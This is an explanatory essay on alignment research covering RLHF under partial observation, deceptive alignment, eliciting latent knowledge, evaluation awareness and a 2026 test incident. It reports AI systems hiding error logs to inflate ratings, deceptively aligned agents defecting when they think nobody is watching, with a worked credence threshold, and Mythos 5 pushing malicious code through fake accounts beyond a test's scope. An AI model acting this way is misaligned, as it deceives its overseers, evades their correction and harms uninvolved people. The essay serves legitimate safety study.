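The same applies when people rate an AI's answers. Dragan gives the example of someone with an addiction who approves of replies that feed it, although on reflection they would rather quit. She recommends that AI systems keep a range of possible reward functions, which helps when the data are ambiguous. If people like a few emojis, for instance, the AI should remain unsure whether they would like hundreds. But Dragan adds that this does not help when the feedback is systematically biased, because the AI will still draw wrong conclusions.

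### Deference when the prior excludes the truth

In the original off-switch game, an AI that is unsure what a person wants has an incentive to let her decide. Some researchers hope that this uncertainty will keep advanced AI systems deferential even if their first guesses about human values are poor. Carey (2018), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that the incentive can disappear if the programmers make a mistake in the set of reward functions the AI considers possible.

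Suppose an assistant can get Alice a discount by giving a travel company her address book. It considers only two possibilities, which it thinks are equally likely. Either she cares about price, which would make the deal worth 5 to her, or she cares about convenience, which would make it worth 3. In fact she cares about her friends' privacy, and the deal is worth −10 to her. The assistant believes she gives the wrong answer 2% of the time. By its estimate, going ahead is worth 4 and asking is worth 0.98 × 4 = 3.92, so it does not ask.

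Even if Alice finds out and objects, the assistant learns nothing about what she wants. It gives her objection a probability of 2% whether she cares about price or convenience, so the odds between the two stay the same, and it treats the objection as a mistake on her part. The assistant is uncertain about what she wants, but it considers no possibility under which she would be likely to object.

Giving the truth a small probability would change this. If the assistant gives privacy a 1% chance, asking is worth 3.88 and going ahead 3.86, so it asks. One refusal raises the probability of privacy to about 33%, and a second raises it to 96% if her slips are independent. Even without thinking of privacy specifically, the assistant could set aside 1% for "she has some objection I have not thought of", but the designer would then have to decide how bad such an objection might be.

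Eliezer Yudkowsky raised another objection, which he called the problem of fully updated deference. An AI might learn so much about a person from other sources, such as her messages, that it would learn nothing new from her decision and have no reason to wait for it. Defenders of the approach can reply that she would lose nothing, because such an AI already knows what she wants. This is a good reply if the AI has learned the truth. But if the truth was never among its hypotheses, more evidence only makes it surer of whichever wrong hypothesis fits best, as with the café customer. The two objections are therefore most serious together, when the AI has stopped learning from people and is wrong about them.

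Carey suggests looking for systems that obey a shutdown command under weaker assumptions. For example, it would be better to rely on one small, verified piece of software than on the AI's entire prior being right.

### Asking for help and planning for the worst

An AI that keeps several candidate goals can act when they all call for the same action and ask a person when they don't. In CoinRun, it would run right if the coin was at the end and ask if the coin was anywhere else. This works if the true goal is among the candidates and the person answers correctly. If all the candidates call for the same harmful action, as in the address book example, the AI will not ask.

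In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and colleagues (2024) tested several rules for when a CoinRun agent should ask for help. Asking improved performance, but rules that relied on the agent's internal state tended to trigger a request only after it had made a mistake. They also found signs that the agent did not represent the coin internally. If the coin is missing from both an agent's goals and its representation of the level, the agent cannot detect that two goals differ about the coin.

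*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that plans for the worst plausible case. The agent ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold. It then compares policies by their worst case across those models, as in robust dynamic programming, and it can hand decisions to a human mentor.

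Whether a pessimistic assistant leaves the address book alone depends on the chosen total. Suppose the assistant gives privacy a probability of 0.5% and splits the rest evenly between price and convenience. If it maximises expected value, it goes ahead without asking, because that is worth 3.93 and asking is worth 3.90. A pessimistic assistant with a total of 99% does the same, since price and convenience cover 99.5%. With a total of 99.9%, it has to include privacy, and the worst case becomes −10, so it leaves the address book alone.

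Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, avoid causing any kind of event that has never happened before. In the long run, it does at least as well as its mentor and almost never needs to ask the mentor for help. The proof assumes that the agent's set of models includes the true one, and the agent's safety also depends on the mentor. If the set is wide, the agent may leave most decisions to the mentor for a long time, because almost any action looks disastrous under some model.

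Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, apply a similar idea to a separate guard that checks an AI's proposed actions. For each hypothesis about the world, the guard multiplies the hypothesis's probability by the chance of harm if it is true. It then judges the action by the hypothesis with the largest product. Suppose there are three:

| Probability of the hypothesis | Chance of harm if it is true | Product |
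|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| 9% | 2% | 0.18% |
| 1% | 50% | 0.50% |

The average chance of harm is the sum of the products, about 0.8%. A guard that used this average and allowed up to 1% would let the action through. The cautious guard uses the 50% from the last row and blocks the action.

This rule also gives a bound on the real danger. Let c be the hypothesis that the guard uses and t the true one. Since c has the largest product,

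harm(t) ≤ [P(c) / P(t)] × harm(c).

If the second hypothesis in the table were true, the bound would be (1/9) × 50%, or about 5.6%, compared with an actual chance of 2%. The bound becomes looser as the probability the guard gives the true hypothesis falls, and there is no bound if that probability is zero.

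## Arguments that need an overseer who cannot see everything

An AI can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback when people misjudge what it has done. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball and evaluators judged it from videos. They sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. The evaluators knew what they wanted, but they had state uncertainty about where the hand was, and the training treated their verdicts as if they had seen everything. A common argument is that an AI trained this way will learn to look good, even when that conflicts with doing well.

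### Apparent return

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out this argument for reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In RLHF, people compare pairs of AI outputs, developers fit a reward function to their choices, and the AI trains to maximise that function. The model has five steps:

1. The AI produces a sequence of states s with return G(s), the total reward by the human's own values.
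2. The human sees only an observation O(s), such as a log file.
3. She forms a belief B(s′ | O(s)), a probability for each sequence s′ that might lie behind the observation.
4. She compares two observations by their expected returns under this belief, and picks the better one more reliably when the difference is large.
5. The learning algorithm assumes that she saw the sequences themselves.

If each sequence always produces the same observation, then with enough comparisons the algorithm infers, up to a constant,

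G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) G(s′), summed over all sequences s′.

G is the true return of a sequence, and G_obs is the return as it appears to the human. The true value J(π) of a policy π is the average of G over the sequences it produces, and its apparent value J_obs(π) is the average of G_obs. RLHF selects the policy with the highest apparent value. If the human sees everything, G_obs equals G, so J_obs equals J.

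### The hidden error message

In the main example, an AI assistant has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics processors. Installing the drivers earns 1 point, installing CUDA earns another 10, and a failed attempt at CUDA loses 5. The assistant can stop after the drivers, try CUDA with normal logging, or try it with error messages switched off. The human sees only the log and dislikes concealment, so a hidden failure loses a further r points.

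A log that reports the drivers and nothing else is ambiguous. The assistant may have stopped, for a total of 1, or hidden a failure, for a total of −4 − r. If she gives the hidden failure a probability of p_H, this silent log appears to be worth 1 − p_H(5 + r). A log that openly shows a failure appears to be worth −4, which is correct. Hiding errors therefore has the higher apparent value whenever

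p_H < 5/(5 + r).

With r = 1, the threshold is 5/6, so she has to be more than 83% sure that a silent log conceals a failure before open logging wins. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the values are:

| Policy | True value | Apparent value at 50% suspicion | Apparent value at 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
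| Try CUDA with errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

RLHF selects the policy that hides errors when suspicion is 50%, and normal logging when it is 90%. The threshold between the two is lower for someone who minds concealment more, and is only 20% when r = 20. When Lang and colleagues trained reward models on a simulated human's choices, the assistant's behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicts.

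More suspicion does not always lead to a better policy. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time. The best policy is then to stop, which is worth 1, while an attempt with normal logging is worth −2.5. But at 90% suspicion, stopping appears to the overseer to be worth −4.4, so RLHF selects the attempt with normal logging. At 50% suspicion, it selects an attempt with errors hidden. No level of suspicion makes RLHF select stopping after the drivers in this example, as long as success is possible, because a hidden attempt leaves the same log as stopping if it fails and a much better-looking log if it succeeds.

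### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define two kinds of error in the human's estimate. The overestimation error E⁺ is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it does not, averaged over the sequences that a policy produces. The underestimation error E⁻ is the same in the other direction. Compared with a reference policy, here the truly best one, a policy shows

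- *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher E⁺ and a higher apparent value;
- *overjustification* if it has a lower E⁻ and a lower true value.

Hiding errors at 50% suspicion is deceptive inflation. Half of the runs end in a hidden failure, which appears to be worth −2 but is actually worth −5, so E⁺ is 1.5, compared with 0 under normal logging. The pointless attempt at 90% suspicion is overjustification, because the assistant gives up real value to avoid an unfair impression. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

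Their Theorem 4.5 assumes that each state always produces the same observation. Suppose that the policy RLHF selects is not truly optimal, and that a truly optimal policy is not one RLHF would select. Then the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof starts from the fact that, for any policy,

J_obs(π) − J(π) = E⁺(π) − E⁻(π).

The selected policy appears better than the optimal one but is actually worse, so the left side, its apparent value minus its true value, is larger. The right side must be larger too, which requires more overestimation or less underestimation. In the CUDA example at 50% suspicion, the left side is 4.5 − 3 = 1.5 for hiding errors and 0 for normal logging. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states the result as an inequality, in which a worse policy can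 be selected only if its evaluation error exceeds the optimal policy's by at least the difference in their true values.

The theorem is hard to dispute because it follows almost directly from its definitions, but it does not show that training will select a bad policy or how bad that policy would be. "Deceptive" here describes only an effect, so the assistant need not intend to mislead or have any idea what the human believes. Overestimation is not by itself a sign of a bad policy either, since Lang and colleagues construct cases in which the best available policy looks better than it is.

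There is some evidence that the effect occurs outside toy examples. Lang and Forré cite experiments by Wen and colleagues (2024) in which language models misled people who had limited time or skill to check answers and programs into overestimating the models' performance. These people could often see the whole answer but lacked the ability to judge it, which Lang and Forré treat as a separate difficulty. A reader may see every line of a mathematical proof and still not know whether it is correct. Telling her that the proof is wrong would fix her feedback, but showing her more of the AI's work might not.

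### Removing what the human does not know

The removal test can start by letting the human see whether CUDA failed and whether the assistant switched off the error messages. She then judges each run correctly, and RLHF trains the assistant to use normal logging.

Lang and colleagues prove that, even with the log unchanged, J_obs equals J if she knows exactly which policy the assistant follows and reasons ideally about how the environment works. For example, if she knows that the assistant always tries CUDA with errors hidden, she can infer from a silent log that the installation failed. The policy then appears to be worth (11 − 5)/2 = 3, which is correct. She could calculate this value without looking at the log.

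| Knowledge supplied | Effect on the failure |
|---|---|
| The human sees what happened in each run | Vanishes |
| The human knows the assistant's policy and reasons ideally | Vanishes |
| The assistant learns what the human really wants | None, because training still rewards the apparent return |
| The learning algorithm learns what the human saw and believed | Vanishes in some cases |

The argument therefore depends on both the human's state uncertainty about the run and their incomplete model of the assistant, which is interaction uncertainty.

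Lang and colleagues call the second removal unrealistic. It is also demanding, because the policy changes during training and the human's knowledge has to keep up. Suppose she learns, correctly, that the assistant currently logs every failure. She will then assume that a log showing no failures means none occurred. If she keeps this belief while training continues, hiding errors will appear to be worth (11 + 1)/2 = 6, and training will move the policy towards hiding them.

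She cannot always solve the problem by voting differently, either. Suppose the best command usually works but occasionally fails visibly, while a mediocre command always leaves the same clean log as a success. If she favours clean logs, the AI learns the mediocre command because it never fails visibly, but if she favours logs with failures, the AI learns to fail.

### Modelling what the human saw

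The last row of the table suggests a remedy that doesn't require the human to see more. If developers know what she believed when she gave her feedback, they can treat it as feedback on what she thought had happened. In the robot example, if she approved because a hand in front of the ball looked like a grasp, developers would count her approval in favour of grasping.

Lang and colleagues tested this by giving the learning algorithm the exact beliefs of a simulated human. They used the CUDA task and a similar one that involves installing NumPy, a Python library. A successful installation earns 5 points and a failed attempt loses 1. The normal log shows only failures. A verbose option also confirms success, but the human loses 1 point because the log is long.

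| Task and chance of success | Human's belief on seeing a silent log | Standard RLHF | RLHF with her beliefs modelled | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% that it hides a failure | Hides errors | Hides errors | Normal logging |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% that it hides a failure | Tries with normal logging | Stops | Stops |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% that NumPy is installed | Stops | Normal logging | Normal logging |
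| NumPy, 50% | 10% that NumPy is installed | Verbose logging | Normal logging | Normal logging |

Modelling the human's beliefs gave the best policy in three of the four cases, and standard RLHF never did. But Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the second row to luck, because in both CUDA cases the feedback did not contain enough information to determine what she wanted.

Their Theorem 5.2 shows that two return functions lead to the same feedback if they differ only by a constant and a function G′ that averages to zero under the human's belief for every observation. G′ must also be a return function that some assignment of rewards to states could produce. Lang and colleagues call the set of such functions the ambiguity, and write it as ker **B** ∩ im **Γ**, where **B** turns returns into the human's expectations and **Γ** turns rewards into returns. If the ambiguity contains only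 zero, the human's feedback determines the return function up to a constant.

In the CUDA task, a successful installation leaves the same log whether error messages were on or off. The true value is 11 in both cases. If the human thinks the cases are equally likely, an algorithm can learn only their average value from her feedback, so values of 1 with messages on and 21 with messages off would fit that feedback equally well. An algorithm that learned those values would score hiding errors at (21 − 5)/2 = 8 and normal logging at (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5.

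The NumPy task does not have this problem. A silent log may mean that the assistant stopped or that NumPy installed quietly, but we can work out the value of stopping from the other logs. If we set that value to zero, a silent log appears to be worth 4.5 to a human who is 90% sure that NumPy was installed, so a quiet success must be worth 4.5/0.9 = 5.

If the overseer's feedback leaves no ambiguity about the return function, a small error in the model of her beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred return. Lang and colleagues show that when the return function is ambiguous, some return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse policies than standard RLHF does.

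Finding out what real people believe is harder, since nobody assigns probabilities to every possible history of a computer. Lang and Forré replace complete histories with features, such as "the hand grasped the ball", and describe a person's belief by how strongly she thinks each feature is present. The ambiguity disappears if her beliefs about all the observations together span every combination of features that can occur. They also prove that the developer's model need not match her beliefs exactly, as long as it can represent any values and feedback that the true model allows and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such models from the internal features of large AI models, but have not tested this.

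### Giving the overseer more to see

Li and colleagues object that someone has to specify belief models by hand, which is impractical for open-ended work in ordinary language. They instead add a second AI, a monitor, that reads the full record of what the agent did and reports any deception. A separate verifier checks each report against the record. The monitor is rewarded for correct reports, and the agent loses points when the verifier confirms a report.

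They prove that if the verifier is perfect and the penalty is large enough, the agent does not deceive and the monitor reports accurately in every equilibrium of their game. The expected penalty has to exceed the extra evaluation error the agent gains by deceiving. In the CUDA example at 50% suspicion, hiding errors gains the agent 1.5 points of evaluation error per run, and half of the runs contain a failure it could hide, so a penalty of more than 3 points per hidden failure would be enough. The result still holds if the verifier makes some mistakes, as long as they are too small to make a false report score better than a true one and the penalty remains large enough.

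Li and colleagues tested their method on role-playing, web search and online shopping tasks. In the role-playing tasks, it beat the strongest alternative by 26% at reducing deception. It still helped when the monitor was less capable than the agent. The agents had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for frontier systems. The method also requires a record of the relevant facts, which may not exist yet when someone rates advice before acting on it. *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating the consequences first, so that people can give feedback in hindsight.

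### Assistants that hide information to help

In the arguments so far, the AI hides information because training rewards appearances. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) ask whether an assistant that shares the human's goals would ever hide information. They define an action as *interfering with observations* if it gives the human less information than another available action with the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward.

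Often a well-meaning assistant has no reason to interfere with what the human sees. In one example, CUDA installs half the time, and the human then decides whether to run an experiment that gains 1 point if CUDA is installed and loses 2 if it is not. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it. With a log, she runs it only when the installation has succeeded, for an average of 0.5, so the assistant turns the log on. The human starts out knowing as little as in Lang and colleagues' example, but this assistant is pursuing the true return, so it no longer has an incentive to hide errors.

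In another example, the human wants to install one of several available versions of CUDA. Only the assistant knows which are compatible with her other software. It cannot send her messages, but it can remove versions from the list she sees. Suppose four versions are available and one is compatible. She has a 25% chance of choosing it from the full list, and she is certain to choose it if the assistant removes the other three. The assistant's best policy is to remove them, and she can respond to the shorter list as if it were complete.

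As in the File Deletion Game, the behaviour depends on a fact that the assistant knows and the human does not. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the assistant has no private information, some optimal pair of policies involves no interfering actions. The same is true if the assistant can send the human unlimited messages without penalty, although in practice messages take time to read and people can misunderstand them.

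Emmons and colleagues found two other reasons for the assistant to interfere. One is that it is uncertain about what the human wants. Suppose it has to choose computers for her later and doesn't know whether she prefers machines built for graphics processors or for ordinary processors. If both machines on offer now are the same type, it can learn her preference by making one look like the other type and watching which she picks. If she stated her preference, the assistant would no longer have this reason to interfere.

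The other reason is human error, and it can arise even when neither side has private information. Suppose the human has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A short summary tells her which is better, while the full manual also gives the values. She picks the better option with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference in expected value as she sees it. With the summary, d is 4 and she averages 3.93. With the manual, she often chooses wrongly when the difference is 1 and averages only 3.86, so the assistant does better to withhold the manual.

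If the human knows the assistant's policy, her beliefs remain accurate on average even when the assistant interferes, so Emmons and colleagues do not call this deception. For example, if she knows that the assistant removes only incompatible versions, she learns something from the shorter list. Without knowing the policy, she cannot tell a helpful omission from a harmful one.

### The AI's goals as a hidden state

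The goals an AI already has are hidden from its overseer. In her decision problem, they are part of the state, and she can use Bayes' rule to update her beliefs about them when she observes the AI's behaviour. She also faces interaction uncertainty about what the AI will do next, which may remain even if she knows its goals.

Suppose the overseer gives a 10% probability to the AI having a harmful goal. As with the training levels in CoinRun, tasks that the AI would complete equally well with or without that goal leave this probability unchanged. Now suppose she can also read the reasoning the AI writes down before it acts, and a harmful plan appears there in 50% of tasks if the AI has the goal and in 1% if it doesn't. After one task, her probability would rise to about 85% if the reasoning included a harmful plan and fall to about 5% if it didn't.

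When the overseer cannot find out, she can still limit what the AI can influence. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) consider a designer who wants an AI's help deciding which patients to treat. Treating a patient is worth 1 if the patient needs it and −1 otherwise. The designer knows that 40% of patients need treatment but not which ones, so without the AI the best policy is to treat nobody, for a payoff of 0.

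The designer now gives the AI an attribute that divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and asks how it relates to the need for treatment. In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment and the AI reports this, so the designer treats that group and gets a payoff of 0.4. In the worst case, the facts are the same, but the AI reports that two-thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody in the smaller group does. The designer cannot detect the lie because it agrees with the known total of 40%, and so treats the larger group and gets −0.6.

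If the designer gives the best case a weight of 60% and the worst case 40%, using this attribute is worth nothing on average. Suppose the attribute instead picks out only 19% of patients. At most 49% of the others can need treatment (0.40/0.81), so the AI cannot persuade the designer to treat them with any report consistent with the known total. The best and worst payoffs are then 0.19 and −0.19, which average 0.038 under the same weights. Knowing whether the AI was aligned would raise the average to 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, because the designer could use the first attribute with an aligned AI and ignore a misaligned one.

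Fudenberg and Liang find more generally that a cautious designer should reveal attributes that identify rare groups of patients and leave the remaining patients grouped together. They assume that a misaligned AI has full information and aims to do harm, so their worst case is more severe than with an AI that is indifferent to patients.

### Eliciting what a model knows

An overseer could also try to get the hidden facts from the AI, which may know, for example, that the installation failed. In 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Xu named this problem *eliciting latent knowledge*. As *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains, they contrasted two ways a model might answer questions. A "direct translator" reports what the model internally represents, while a "human simulator" reports what a person would conclude from the evidence she can see.

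Training a model to be a direct translator rather than a human simulator is hard. Suppose developers ask the assistant whether CUDA failed, and the human grades its answers. When the log is complete, both kinds of model answer correctly. When the log conceals a failure and she trusts it, she marks the direct translator's true answer as wrong. The developers could use only cases she can check, but in those cases both models give the same answers, just as the two goals in CoinRun led to the same behavior during training.

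In 2024, Lang and colleagues described the problem as unsolved, and researchers are still working on its basic parts. There is good evidence that models contain knowledge that does not appear in their outputs. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites Burns and colleagues (2022), who found, without using labelled answers, patterns in models' internal activity that track whether a statement is true. Interpretability, the study of such internal workings, could let an overseer check facts without relying on what a model writes.

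*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) studies three families of models trained to keep secrets. Auditors uncovered the secrets more often with special elicitation techniques, some of which needed only the model's outputs and others access to its internals. *MechELK* (2026) applies interpretability tools to three open models, and its tests include models trained to give wrong answers while still encoding the right ones. The title of *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (October 2026) suggests that researchers are still trying to build better test models.

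Researchers can check whether a method finds a secret they planted in a model, but an overseer who needs the method in practice doesn't know the right answer to check against. She also needs the model's knowledge in terms she understands, and Lang and colleagues point out that a model may not use the same concepts as people do.

Reading a model's written reasoning avoids much of this translation, but it only helps if the reasoning reflects what leads to the model's actions. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tested frontier models for the UK AI Security Institute. They found, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make these models possible to oversee are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

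## Arguments that turn on whether the AI knows it is being tested

An overseer who cannot read an AI's goals from its reasoning or internals can still test its behaviour, but good behaviour in a test is weak evidence about those goals if the AI recognises the test and has a reason to pass it.

### Deceptive alignment

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, described how training might produce such an AI. Suppose training leaves an AI with a goal other than the one being rewarded. If the AI works out what training rewards, and that a poor score will change its own goal, it has a reason to score well for now so that its goal survives. Hubinger and colleagues call this *deceptive alignment*, and they call the AI's later switch to pursuing its own goal *defection*.

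In a toy example, training rewards a robot for reaching corner A of a small grid, but the robot's own goal is to reach corner B in as many runs as possible. There are five runs. If the robot goes to B in either of the first two, the designer changes its goal to A. The designer makes no changes during the last three. A robot that knows this can go to A twice, keep its goal, and then go to B three times. If it heads for B in the first run instead, it gets there only once.

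We can treat the AI's choice at any one moment as a bet. Behaving well pays 0. Defecting gains G if nobody is observing and costs L if somebody is, because the overseer will then correct the AI or switch it off. If c is the AI's credence (its subjective probability) that it is unobserved, defecting pays when

cG − (1 − c)L > 0, or equivalently c > L/(G + L).

If L is nine times G, the threshold is 0.9, so the AI defects only when it is more than 90% sure that nobody is observing. Now suppose that the overseer observes one situation in five and the AI cannot tell which. Its credence is 80%, so it behaves well every time. The removal test then gives these results:

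| Knowledge supplied | Effect on the failure |
|---|---|
| The AI can always tell whether anyone is observing | Appears, in the four situations out of five that nobody observes |
| The overseer knows the AI's goal before deployment | Cannot occur, if she then retrains the AI or withholds it |
| The AI learns more about what the designer wants | None, because it does not share the designer's goal |

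The AI's state uncertainty about who is observing therefore helps protect against defection. The argument depends on the overseer not knowing the AI's goal, since she would not knowingly deploy an AI that was waiting to defect.

The deterrent works only if L is large, and L consists mostly of what the AI could still achieve later. Suppose that the robot in the grid cannot tell which run it is in. If it always behaves, it never reaches B, so it has little to lose. Its best plan is to go to B with a fixed probability p on each run, for an average of

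p + p(1 − p) + 3p(1 − p)²

visits to B. The first two terms are visits during training and the third is visits afterwards. The average is highest when p is 5/9, or about 56%, where it is 1.13 visits instead of 3. (Hubinger and colleagues give 61%, which does not quite follow from these rules.) Uncertainty doesn't stop this robot from defecting, but about 80% of the time the robot gives itself away during training.

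### Premises that remain to be shown

The argument depends on the AI having a persistent goal, meaning one that concerns what happens even after training has changed the AI. An AI that cared only about the current episode would pursue its goal at once, and training could correct it. Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear when training would favour persistent goals. They think it is most likely to do so when a task requires planning between episodes or when actions have lasting consequences.

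The AI must also be aware of its situation, meaning it knows that something is selecting it for its behaviour and roughly what behaviour that is. It could learn this from training or from information it encounters in its work. For instance, an AI that forecasts technology stocks may read a lot about how companies train AI.

Finally, the AI has to plan across episodes, giving up something now because it expects correction to stop. It is unlikely to learn by trial and error that correction can stop, so it would have to infer this or start out inclined to believe it. Watching for a chance to defect also uses computation that an honest AI could spend on the task. But a deceptive AI can look up what people want when it needs to, so it may be simpler than one with a full description of their wishes built into its goal. Hubinger and colleagues called their analysis speculative, and later evidence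 is mostly about awareness.

### How often models recognise tests

In November 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) described tests of whether models would sabotage work. It found the results encouraging, but warned that sophisticated models might sabotage work only when confident of success, and that its method might not catch this. The threshold predicts such selective sabotage.

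Models released in 2026 often consider that they may be in a test. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model privately considered this possibility in about 29% of transcripts. For later models, Anthropic has used a stricter measure. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores how far the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape what it did. A score of 6 or more out of 10 means that the evidence links this awareness to a concrete choice. The LessWrong user cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports the share of transcripts with such scores:

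| Model | Transcripts where awareness of a test shaped a choice |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

cheema objects that Anthropic has offered little or no estimate of how this awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, either in direction or in size. Without such an estimate, test results are hard to interpret. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and never in one that it recognises as a test of its conduct. If it recognises 80% of tests, it will misbehave in 2% of them. A successor with the same disposition that recognises 95% of tests will misbehave in 0.5%, and will look four times as safe.

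A different belief can make a model behave worse in a test than it would in real use. The model may conclude that its surroundings are simulated, so nothing it does can hurt anyone, without suspecting that the test is about its conduct. Researchers call this simulation awareness, and it became the central issue in a real incident.

### The July 2026 incident and its replay

In July 2026, UK AISI ran cybersecurity tests in which models had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The tests deliberately allowed internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were off, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In nine of 43 runs, Anthropic's Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainer had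 nothing to do with the test, and used fake accounts to press for approval. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

Mythos 5 had referred to the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. In August, the institute was not yet sure how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). One possible explanation was therefore state uncertainty, meaning that the model attacked a real person because it did not know the person was real.

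*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by giving the model evidence that its situation was real. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its code and replaced wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated. They also added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the model was on the real internet. Mythos 5 then resumed the task for up to 50 turns, with a simulator supplying the results of its actions so that it could do no harm. Separately, the researchers asked it about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

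The added facts changed what the model said about the attack but not whether it continued it. Given about four of them, the model said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Given all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs, counting preparations as well as attempts. If the original explanation were right, the true facts would have stopped the attack. They did not even make it rarer, so the model did not have to be ignorant of them to fail, at least from that point in the run.

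An explicit instruction had much more effect. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. Such a section states what the task permits as well as supplying a fact about the world. But prohibitions did not always work. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that configuration errors in the original tests had put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in 7 of the 10 runs with this error.

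### What the replay can establish

A model may not use a fact it has been given. Mythos 5 sometimes went on arguing that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred from a file written for an AI coding assistant that the maintainer must be an AI, although many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument in models' answers, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suggest that training may have rewarded conclusions that let a model finish its task. If they are right, the model's error came more from weighing evidence badly than from missing facts.

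The replay also began after the model had chosen its plan. XenoSpectrum reports that recognising harm early reduced attacks, but that models almost never stopped once they had begun attacking. Telling Mythos 5 at the start that the maintainer was real might therefore have changed its behaviour.

The replay also doesn't test deceptive alignment, because it changed what the model had read about its target but nothing about whether anyone was watching. A deceptively aligned AI would have behaved well in the original test if it had thought it was being watched, whereas Mythos 5 misbehaved where its testers could see it. Järviniemi and colleagues think its motive was probably to complete the task, though they acknowledge that this is difficult to analyse. Testing deceptive alignment would require changing whether the AI believes it is being watched while keeping the task and the target the same.

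The replay does show that a model's answers to questions can be a poor guide to its actions. Five other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, also frequently continued the attack under conditions in which they said it would harm real people. This result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. The researchers also studied only cybersecurity tasks and relied on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect how the models reached their decisions.

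### Why newer models did better

Anthropic published its own assessment on the same day as the institute. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic rated the case about as serious as an earlier Mythos 5 incident, although the model departed somewhat less from its task this time because it tried permitted methods first. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes that incident and three others. In all four, the testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. A removal experiment might turn out differently for these incidents because the models started with false information.

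Anthropic and UK AISI both found that newer models behaved much better than Mythos 5. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, while UK AISI cannot rule out that the newer models recognised the test. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios that offered a chance to attack an outside party. Mythos 5 took the attack to its last stage in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. But Mythos 5 considered in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer Anthropic models did this much more often. Training and test awareness changed together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

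A model can also score zero because of practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 never reached the last stage either, but such obstacles were the main reason it gave for stopping, so a more capable model with the same inclinations might go further. GPT-6 Astra's result is harder to interpret. It reached the last stage in 32% of runs, but in 89% it correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment when a model says it is in a simulation, because models also say this when it is false. OpenAI found such statements in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic.

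### More realistic tests

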